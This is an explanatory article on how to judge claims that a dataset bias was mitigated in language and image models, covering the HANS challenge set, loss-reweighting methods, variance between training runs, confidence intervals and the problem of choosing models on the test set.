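# How to judge whether a dataset bias was successfully mitigated: challenge sets, model selection and held-out biases

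## What is claimed when a study says it removed a bias?

The examples used to train a machine learning model often contain patterns that predict the right answer but are not part of the task. Such a pattern is called an artifact, or dataset bias. A model that relies on an artifact has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on other data. A mitigation, which many papers call debiasing, is a change to the data, the model or the training procedure that should stop a model from using a shortcut. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, and the usual evidence that one works is a higher score on a challenge set, a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

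The same kind of evidence appears in work on image classification, answering questions about pictures, and the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. Much of the early work, though, dealt with a single task whose artifacts are easy to see.

### Natural language inference and its artifacts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for how the second relates to the first. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, contradiction means that it is false if the premise is true, and neutral means that the premise does not settle whether it is true. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives an example of contradiction in which the premise is "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" and the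 hypothesis is "There is no teacher in the room".

The usual training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), with 392,702 sentence pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and their writing habits correlate with the labels. For example, negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so words such as "no", "not" and "nobody" often appear in hypotheses labelled as contradictions. In the large datasets of this type, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label most pairs correctly, so the hypotheses must contain information about their labels.

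A strong artifact in a dataset does not always produce a shortcut in a model trained on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked this for ten patterns in MNLI. They had a language model edit sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, then measured how far a classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more training, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of contradiction are ten times as high when it is present.

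### Training, choosing and testing a model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels. Researchers normally divide their data into three parts: a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set kept for a final score.

Model selection means choosing the hyperparameters, the stopping point or the checkpoint to report. Hyperparameters are settings that people fix before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment to the model or the number of passes through the data. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different moments of a run. Models can also differ because of the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed controls things like the order of the training examples,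 so the same training with a different seed gives a different model.

An in-distribution test uses data from the same source as the training set, so a shortcut that worked in training works again. An out-of-distribution test, such as a challenge set, uses data in which the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

### HANS, a test set on which a shortcut fails

The best-known challenge set for natural language inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it around three shortcuts, each of which leads to the answer "entailment":

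- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. This rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. It wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. It wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

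Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the rules. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and cover these pairs with a second shortcut about negation.

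For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They filled each of the thirty templates with 1,000 different combinations of words, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half entailed and half not. It has only two labels, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored about 84% on that dataset. On HANS, all four models were nearly perfect on the entailed half but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed half, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on non-entailed pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% correct, but their accuracy was similar on both halves (75% and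 77%). The models' errors were almost all on the non-entailed half, as expected if they relied on the shortcuts.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so overall accuracy can hide the fact that a model gets every non-entailment example wrong. Image studies address the same problem by reporting worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train models to recognize blond hair. Most of the blond people are women, so a model can use signs of gender as a shortcut. Combining hair color with gender gives four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. If blond men made up 1% of the photographs, a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 99% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

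Real gaps are smaller but still large. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic online comments. They grouped the comments by two labels and eight demographic identities that a comment might mention, which gave sixteen groups. Accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst group. In language inference, the non-entailed half of HANS serves as the worst group.

### Three ways to change the loss

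Three mitigations recur in this literature, and all start by training a bias-only model, a deliberately weak classifier that sees only the features the researchers distrust. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses five features, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. If this model gets a training example right with confidence, the shortcut solves that example.

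On example $i$, the bias-only model gives label $k$ probability $b_i(k)$, and the main model gives it probability $p_i(k)$. The correct label is $y_i$. Ordinary training minimizes the average of $-\log p_i(y_i)$ over the examples.

**Example reweighting** makes the easy examples count for less:

$$L_i = -\,(1 - b_i(y_i))\,\log p_i(y_i)$$

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, reweighting gives the example a tenth of its normal weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use debiased focal loss, which squares that weight, reducing it to a hundredth. Reweighting needs some examples on which the bias-only model does badly. In one of Clark and colleagues' synthetic tests, the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and the method had little effect.

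**Product of experts** multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and applies the usual loss to the result:

$$\hat p_i(k) = \frac{p_i(k)\,b_i(k)}{\sum_j p_i(j)\,b_i(j)}, \qquad L_i = -\log \hat p_i(y_i)$$

An untrained main model might give each label a probability of one third, while a bias-only model gives "entailment" 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If "entailment" is correct, the product of the two models already gives it 0.9, so the loss is about 0.1 and the example changes the main model little. If "neutral" is correct, the loss is about 3.0 and the example changes the main model much more. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the loss is the same as in ordinary training. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

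The derivation of this method assumes that, once the label is known, the biased features provide no information about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks this assumption, and the main model overcorrected and learned a bias against the planted cue. On test data where the cue was random, the label indicated by the cue received an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% expected from an unbiased model.

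**Confidence regularization** keeps every example at full weight and changes the target. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and record its probabilities $t_i(k)$. They then flatten these in proportion to $\beta_i = b_i(y_i)$, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, and train a new model to match the flattened version:

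$$s_i(k) = \frac{t_i(k)^{\,1-\beta_i}}{\sum_j t_i(j)^{\,1-\beta_i}}, \qquad L_i = -\sum_k s_i(k)\,\log p_i(k)$$

When $\beta_i$ is 0, the teacher's probabilities don't change, and as $\beta_i$ approaches 1, they approach one third each. If the teacher gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, a $\beta_i$ of 0.8 lowers the 0.9 to about 0.47. The model still learns the right answer on such examples, but with less confidence. The motive was that reweighting and product of experts both discard part of the training signal, and in-distribution accuracy often suffers.

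Researchers can also change the data by filtering out examples that a simple model solves or by generating new ones that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. Clark and colleagues avoided this approach because it makes test sets like HANS too easy.

### The results table

Clark and colleagues report their BERT results with a column for the challenge set and a column for in-distribution data, a format most later papers follow.

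| Training method | HANS (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Example reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 66.15 | 83.97 |

Learned-Mixin is a product of experts in which the main model sets the weight of the bias-only model for each example. The "+H" version adds a penalty that keeps that weight from falling to zero. Plain reweighting scores highest on HANS, where it gains 6.8 points, but it loses 0.7 points on MNLI.

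A gain of 6.8 points is better described as reducing the bias than as removing it. On 30,000 pairs it amounts to some 2,000 more correct answers, but the pairs come from thirty templates, and a model that went from total failure to total success on just two of them would gain 6.7 points. The final accuracy matters too. If BERT stayed near 100% on the entailed half, its accuracy on the non-entailed half rose from about 25% to about 38%, still worse than guessing. If its accuracy on the entailed half fell, its accuracy on the non-entailed half ended higher than that. A reader cannot work out the split from the overall score.

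These figures are dated. BERT is small by present standards, and developers of large language models seldom report language inference scores. As of late 2024, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, could name only GPT-3 as a major release that had reported them. Scores published by researchers since then vary widely with the model and the set-up. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without giving it any examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, close to guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

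The old pattern is clearest in models that researchers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a small part of MNLI. Llama 3.1 8B, roughly seventy times the size of the BERT model above, scored 92.0% on MNLI and 69.6% on HANS, with 99.9% on the entailed half of HANS and 39.2% on the non-entailed half. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1% on the two halves. Neither is a leading model of late 2026, and other language models may do better, but these figures show that a larger model can still lean strongly towards "entailment" after training on MNLI.

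This form of evidence is also still in use. Ravuru and Srivastava report that a variant of product of experts raises BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%, with MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of ordinary training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the 2019 method to SNLI, an older dataset related to MNLI. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) treats the non-entailed half of HANS as the worst group but also tests on six other shortcut sets, which is already a more demanding test than the two-column table.

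### From the table to the claim

Readers usually conclude from such a table that the new BERT has stopped using word overlap as a shortcut, or uses it less, and judges the meaning of the sentences instead. They reason that ordinary BERT relied on word overlap, while the new BERT does better where overlap misleads and almost as well as before on MNLI. Utama and colleagues doubted this inference early on, asking whether the methods give a model a better grasp of language or simply bias it in another direction.

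The conclusion holds only if the gain would appear again if someone repeated the training. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs of BERT on HANS. Ordinary BERT trained on MNLI scores 62% on HANS in their table, 61% in Utama and colleagues' table and 52% in Min and colleagues' table. This spread is wider than the gain from reweighting.

A claim to have removed a bias also requires that the researchers did not use the test set to make decisions about the method. Clark and colleagues did no tuning for the reweighting row, but they report choosing the strength of the "+H" penalty using scores on the test set. Their bias-only model raises a milder version of the same concern, since its features describe the patterns that McCoy and colleagues had built HANS around. Word overlap was the targeted bias, the one that the mitigation was designed to remove, so a good result on it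 is little evidence about biases that nobody had in mind.

Finally, the model must not have replaced the old shortcut with another one. Such a replacement is called bias substitution, and McCoy and colleagues found a likely case of it. They added most of the HANS templates to BERT's training data and held a few back. The added data included many passive premises whose hypotheses did not follow, and BERT then got 0% on the held-back passives whose hypotheses did follow. It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Min and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the model's HANS score from 82% to 87%, but they traced the gain to a general shift towards answering "non-entailment".

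In GPT-4o's case the problem was visible in the MNLI score, which fell from 91% to 75%, but such a problem will not always lower that score. Suppose a model stops using word overlap and relies more on negation words. Negation words predict the label in MNLI, so the MNLI score stays high, and the HANS score can rise because the model no longer follows the overlap rule. Both scores would then look the same as if the model had learned to read the sentences properly.

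## Is the gain larger than the variation between training runs?

The ten-point spread in ordinary BERT's HANS scores comes from papers that used different code and settings, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the variation due to chance by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times and changing only the random seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights.

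### One hundred copies of BERT

The 100 copies performed very similarly on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On 72% of the examples, the copies were either all right or all wrong.

The copies also scored similarly on the entailed half of HANS, where every copy reached at least 93% for each of the three shortcuts. Their scores varied widely on the non-entailed half. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the fifteen types of non-entailed example. The standard deviation measures how far a typical run lies from the mean.

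| Shortcut | Type of example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap | Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap | Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Lexical overlap | Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Lexical overlap | Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on subject | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
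| Constituent | Clause after "unless" or similar | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Constituent | Clause after a verb such as "said" | 2 | 42 | 17 | 8 |

No copy got more than 4% of the passives right, so a single run would have been enough to show that BERT fails on them. But accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, so one run could have suggested that BERT cannot do the task at all and another that it does better than guessing.

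Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples as a whole ranged from 5% to 55%. These examples make up a sixth of HANS, so that swing alone moves the overall score by about 8 points. The largest gain that Clark and colleagues report for BERT is smaller, at 6.8 points.

### Why the same training gives different models

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are parameter settings where any small change increases the loss. If several minima are equally good on MNLI, the random seed determines which one a run reaches.

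Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 models. They took the five best and the five worst on the non-entailed lexical overlap examples and blended the parameters of two models at a time:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If two models lie in the same basin of the loss, interpolating between their weights should also give models with low loss. This held for pairs of good models and of bad ones. But the loss on MNLI rose between a good model and a bad one, so the two groups occupy separate basins.

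Models in the basin with better lexical overlap scores tended to do worse on the constituent examples, so the seed seems to determine which shortcut a model tends to use. Longer training may not undo this, since on a paraphrase task, models well inside a basin became more firmly part of it as training went on. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one BERT to the later layers of another and found that the good and bad models differ mainly in the last quarter of the network.

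A mean and standard deviation summarize the scores poorly when runs end up in separate basins. For swapped subjects and objects, the mean is 19% and the standard deviation is 17 points, but no run can score two standard deviations below the mean because accuracy cannot be negative. A mitigation could also raise the mean just by moving more runs into the higher-scoring basin, without changing the models within each basin. Detecting this requires the scores of the individual runs.

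### Is HANS unusual?

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight language inference models with ten seeds each. They tested them on three standard test sets and twelve analysis sets, a group that includes HANS and other challenge sets. To compare the spread on dataset $D$ with the spread on MNLI, they calculated

$$r_D = \frac{s_D}{s_{\text{MNLI}}}\sqrt{\frac{N_D}{N_{\text{MNLI}}}}$$

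where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $N$ the number of examples. The square root corrects for size. If a model's errors on different examples were independent, a larger test set would give a steadier score, and $r_D$ would be near 1 for any set with similar examples.

The largest value was about 27, for RoBERTa-large on a set that tests numerical reasoning. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 5.25 points, compared with 0.17 on MNLI. On HANS, the six pretrained transformer models had values between 6.6 and 18.5. BERT-base, which most of the studies here use, averaged 62.3% on HANS with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and its best and worst runs were about 4 points apart. SNLI-hard, which consists of ordinary test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, was more stable, with values close to 1 for most models.

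Scores also moved a lot within a run. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 training steps, and adjacent checkpoints could have very different scores on the number set, while accuracy on MNLI changed smoothly. The checkpoints' rankings on different standard sets had correlations above 0.95, but the correlations between rankings on standard and analysis sets were much lower. Researchers usually pick a checkpoint by its score on standard validation data, but that score is a poor predictor of which checkpoint will do well on a challenge set.

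Poor checkpoint choice explains only part of the variation between training runs. Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints using 80% of each challenge set and tested them on the rest. BERT's mean on HANS rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation hardly changed (1.57 and 1.51 points). On a word overlap test, the standard deviation tripled, from 0.88 to 2.70 points.

### Examples that fail together

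The rest of the explanation lies in the test sets. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Across seeds $C_i$ is a random variable, and accuracy is the average of $N$ such variables. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. Zhou and colleagues use this to split the variance of accuracy in two:

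$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term comes from single examples that a model gets right with some seeds and wrong with others. It has $N$ parts, none larger than 1/4, so it is at most $1/(4N)$ and shrinks as the test set grows. The second term comes from examples that a model tends to get right or wrong together. It has about $N^2/2$ parts, so dividing by $N^2$ does not make it vanish.

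Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples and a model gets each of them right with half of the seeds. Each $C_i$ then has a variance of 0.25. If the examples are independent, the variance of accuracy is 0.25/1,000 and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. If instead every pair of examples has a correlation of only 0.05, each covariance is 0.0125. The second term then adds almost 0.0125 to the variance of accuracy, and the standard deviation rises to about 11 points, roughly what 20 independent examples would give. Expanding the set to 30,000 examples would reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 points if the examples were independent, but it would stay at about 11 points with the correlation of 0.05.

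Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for BERT. The table gives their square roots in percentage points. The squares of the last two columns add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding.

| Test set | Examples | Total | From single examples | From covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
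| EQUATE, synthetic | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| Stress test, numbers | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

On HANS, nearly all the variance between training runs comes from covariance between examples. The average covariance between two examples is less than 1% of the average variance of one, but 30,000 examples form so many pairs that the covariances add up to far more than the individual variances.

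The two parts of EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, show where the covariance comes from. The synthetic part has five times the standard deviation of the natural part, despite having six times as many examples. Its examples, like those in HANS, were generated by rule. A model that can tell that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge" will probably also be right when the sentences are about senators and artists. If another seed produces a model that cannot, it will get most of that template's 1,000 examples wrong. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples, they saw blocks that matched the templates.

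Results on examples from different templates can also vary together across runs. The pair with the highest covariance was an entailed sentence beginning with "though" and a non-entailed one about what a lawyer thought. Its covariance was 0.278, the maximum possible with ten runs, so BERT must have got both right with the same five seeds and both wrong with the other five.

### How many runs does a claim need?

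Suppose researchers train an ordinary model and a mitigated one with $n$ seeds each, and the scores of both have a standard deviation of $s$. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two means is the observed difference plus or minus

$$t\,s\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $t$ depends on the number of runs. With five seeds for each model, $t$ is 2.31, so a standard deviation of 2 points gives an interval of plus or minus 2.9 points. With three seeds it is plus or minus 4.5.

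Researchers can also start from the gain they hope to detect. To find a true gain of $\delta$ with 80% probability (the power of the test), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds for each model. A 2-point gain with a standard deviation of 2 points takes about 16, and a 1-point gain takes 63. With five seeds each, the chance of detecting a true 2-point gain is only about 29%. The observed gain also has to be at least 2.9 points to count as significant, so if only significant results appear in print, a true gain of 2 points will always look larger than it is.

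These calculations assume that $s$ is known, but a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.2 and 5.7 points.

### Published gains on HANS

Clark and colleagues' table does not show how much scores varied between runs. If each score came from one run and the standard deviation were 2 points, two runs of the same method could easily differ by up to 5.5 points. The 6.8-point gain from reweighting would exceed that, the 5.5-point gain from product of experts would be borderline, and the 1.6- and 3.8-point gains from the two Learned-Mixin versions would be well within it. If the scores were averages over several runs, chance differences between them would be smaller.

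Two later studies report standard deviations. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses a language model to write new sentence pairs and a filter to discard pairs that would strengthen simple correlations with the label. The researchers either add the new pairs to the original data ("augmented") or filter the original data too ("filtered"). *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses product of experts with a very small language model as the bias-only model, so nobody has to specify the bias in advance.

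The last column below applies the interval formula to the published figures, using the average of the two variances for $s^2$. The first four rows are overall HANS scores from the first study, with five runs for each model. The last two rows are Sanh and colleagues' scores on the non-entailed half of HANS, with six runs for each model.

| Model and mitigation | Ordinary (%) | Mitigated (%) | Gain | 95% interval |
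|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, filtered MNLI | 54.4 ± 2.6 | 67.7 ± 3.5 | 13.3 | 8.8 to 17.8 |
| BERT-base, augmented MNLI | 54.4 ± 2.6 | 62.6 ± 5.9 | 8.2 | 1.6 to 14.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, augmented MNLI | 75.7 ± 2.8 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 2.9 | −0.8 to 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, filtered SNLI | 65.3 ± 2.2 | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 to 4.3 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 26.7 ± 6.2 | 56.4 ± 5.9 | 29.7 | 21.9 to 37.4 |
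| BERT-base, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 26.7 ± 6.2 | 41.4 ± 8.3 | 14.6 | 5.3 to 24.0 |

Seed variance can't easily explain any of the gains for BERT-base, though the second interval is so wide that the true gain could be very small. The true gains for the two RoBERTa models could be zero. The researchers took the 2.9-point gain for RoBERTa-large as a sign that their method also helps larger models, but five runs of each are too few to establish that.

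A rerun would almost certainly reproduce both Sanh and colleagues' 30-point gain and the drop in accuracy on the entailed half, from 98.1% to 81.1%. Together, these changes leave an overall gain of about 6 points.

Readers cannot safely use a standard deviation from another paper. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* lists other groups' results with standard deviations of 0.2 points for debiased focal loss and 1.2 for confidence regularization. In its own runs, the standard deviation was 2.6 points for ordinary BERT and 5.9 for BERT with augmented data. A mitigation can therefore change the standard deviation as well as the mean, so researchers need to train both the baseline and the mitigated model more than once.

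### Telling noise from real differences

Two models can get different scores because one is better, or because they are equally good and happened to get different test examples right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separates the two. In the notation used above, the estimated variance of the models' real accuracy, meaning their accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind, is

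$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)\right)$$

This is the total variance minus the part from single examples, so it is almost identical to Zhou and colleagues' covariance term.

On ordinary image tests, training runs differ very little in real accuracy, meaning accuracy over all images of the same kind. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of real accuracy was only 0.033 points. The best quarter of runs on one half of the test set scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

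Training runs differed more on data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on its usual validation set. The figure was 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same objects, and about 0.18 points on two other shifted sets. Some fine-tuning also varies widely between runs, even on data like the training data. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times on a paraphrase task, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times the figure for BERT-base.

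Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers report both parts of the variance. If most of it comes from single examples, a larger test set will give steadier scores. If most of it comes from covariance between examples, as on HANS, the models really differ on that test, and only more training runs will give a reliable average. Calculating the split requires every run's prediction on every example, so readers cannot do it from a results table.

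The estimate is also limited for template-based test sets because it treats the examples as independent draws from a larger population. For HANS, that population is more sentences from the same thirty templates, and a model that does well on those may do badly on sentences from a new template. Zhou and colleagues therefore also call for test sets with more varied words and sentence structures.

### Significance tests across datasets

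Image classifiers often recognize objects by surface texture instead of shape. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022, *BiasBed*) compared plain training with six methods for reducing this bias. They trained a standard image network ten times with each method and tested it on six datasets, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects.

In a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset, the methods' average ranks differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001). In a follow-up Nemenyi test, which compares the methods in pairs, none of the mitigations differed significantly from plain training.

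A gain can be much larger than the variation between training runs and still not be significant in a Nemenyi test. Training on images with altered textures raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures from 22.0% to 53.4%, with standard deviations below 1 point. But the Nemenyi test uses only the ranks of the average scores, so its sample size is the number of datasets, here six, no matter how many runs are averaged. With seven methods and six datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 3.7 places to be significant. One mitigation, the Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network, beat plain training on all six datasets and still had a p-value of 0.74. Plain training had an average rank of 4.25, so even if this method had come first on every dataset, it would have been only 3.25 places ahead, which is too few to be significant.

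Kalischek and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not prove two methods equal, and that more datasets might reveal a difference. Their test assesses whether a method ranks higher across datasets in general. The interval for a single dataset is a better guide than this test to whether a gain on that dataset would recur in a rerun.

They also found large swings within runs. On drawings made of edges, plain training reached 32.4% at its best point and 22.7% at the end, averaged over ten runs. Reporting the best result instead of the final one would therefore add almost ten percentage points through selection alone.

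### Larger models and repeated pretraining

There is less evidence for larger language models, partly because each run costs more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare and uses three itself. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one standard language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. That test was in-distribution, so instability is not confined to challenge sets.

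*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes as if a second run of the same recipe would give the same score. When it changed only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

All these studies repeat the fine-tuning but not the pretraining. McCoy and colleagues guessed that models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the out-of-distribution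 test did.

The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%. A low pretraining loss did not predict which models did best, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included 2 of the 15 most accurate, about as many as a random choice would. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each, and for most, the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less than the pretraining seed did.

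They confirmed part of their explanation in Pythia, a family of real language models, but they observed the spread in the artificial task. If real models vary in the same way, even 100 fine-tuning runs like McCoy and colleagues' show only how one pretrained model responds. A mitigation that works reliably on that model could still fail on another with the same design and training data.

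## What happens when models are chosen on the test set that measures success?

Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much a score varies for one choice of hyperparameters, but not how the researchers arrived at that choice. If they try many versions of a mitigation on HANS and report the best score, it will overstate how well the method works on data they have never looked at. A validation set would normally prevent this, but challenge sets often come without a suitable one.

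### Why ordinary validation data does not work

Validation data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so giving up a shortcut tends to lower the score on it.

An example comes from Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. They trained BERT on MNLI with focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right with confidence:

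$$L_i = -\,(1 - p_i(y_i))^{\gamma}\,\log p_i(y_i)$$

Unlike in debiased focal loss, the weight depends on the main model's own probability, so nobody has to specify the bias. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and larger values reduce the weight of easy examples more. The researchers tried six values of $\gamma$, with five runs for each. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The "hard" MNLI examples are the ones a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

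| $\gamma$ | MNLI | MNLI, hard | HANS | HANS, entailed half | HANS, non-entailed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.2 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 99.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 53.6 | 99.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 98.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 19.8 | 92.7 |

MNLI accuracy is slightly higher at 0 than at any other value, so a researcher who relied on it would choose no mitigation. Selecting on the hard examples would lead to the same choice, because they are meant to defeat a different shortcut from the ones in HANS. Only selecting on HANS itself would lead to a value of 5.

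Clark and colleagues suggest tuning instead on data with a shift related, but not identical, to the one in the test set. None of their datasets came with such data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also note that HANS has no validation set.

### How researchers chose their models

Clark and colleagues used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty in "Learned-Mixin +H", following two earlier papers on visual question answering. They call this an important caveat to that method's results. The values they chose range from 0.005 to 2 depending on the dataset, so no single default would have worked everywhere.

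On HANS, the tuned method still scored lower than plain reweighting, which has nothing to tune. Tuning mattered more on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. On the test's main version, ordinary training scored 42.5 out of 100, the best untuned method scored 47.2, and the tuned method scored 51.8. The nine-point gain in the paper's abstract therefore depends on the tuned method, and so does the twelve-point gain on VQA-CP, a challenge set of questions about pictures.

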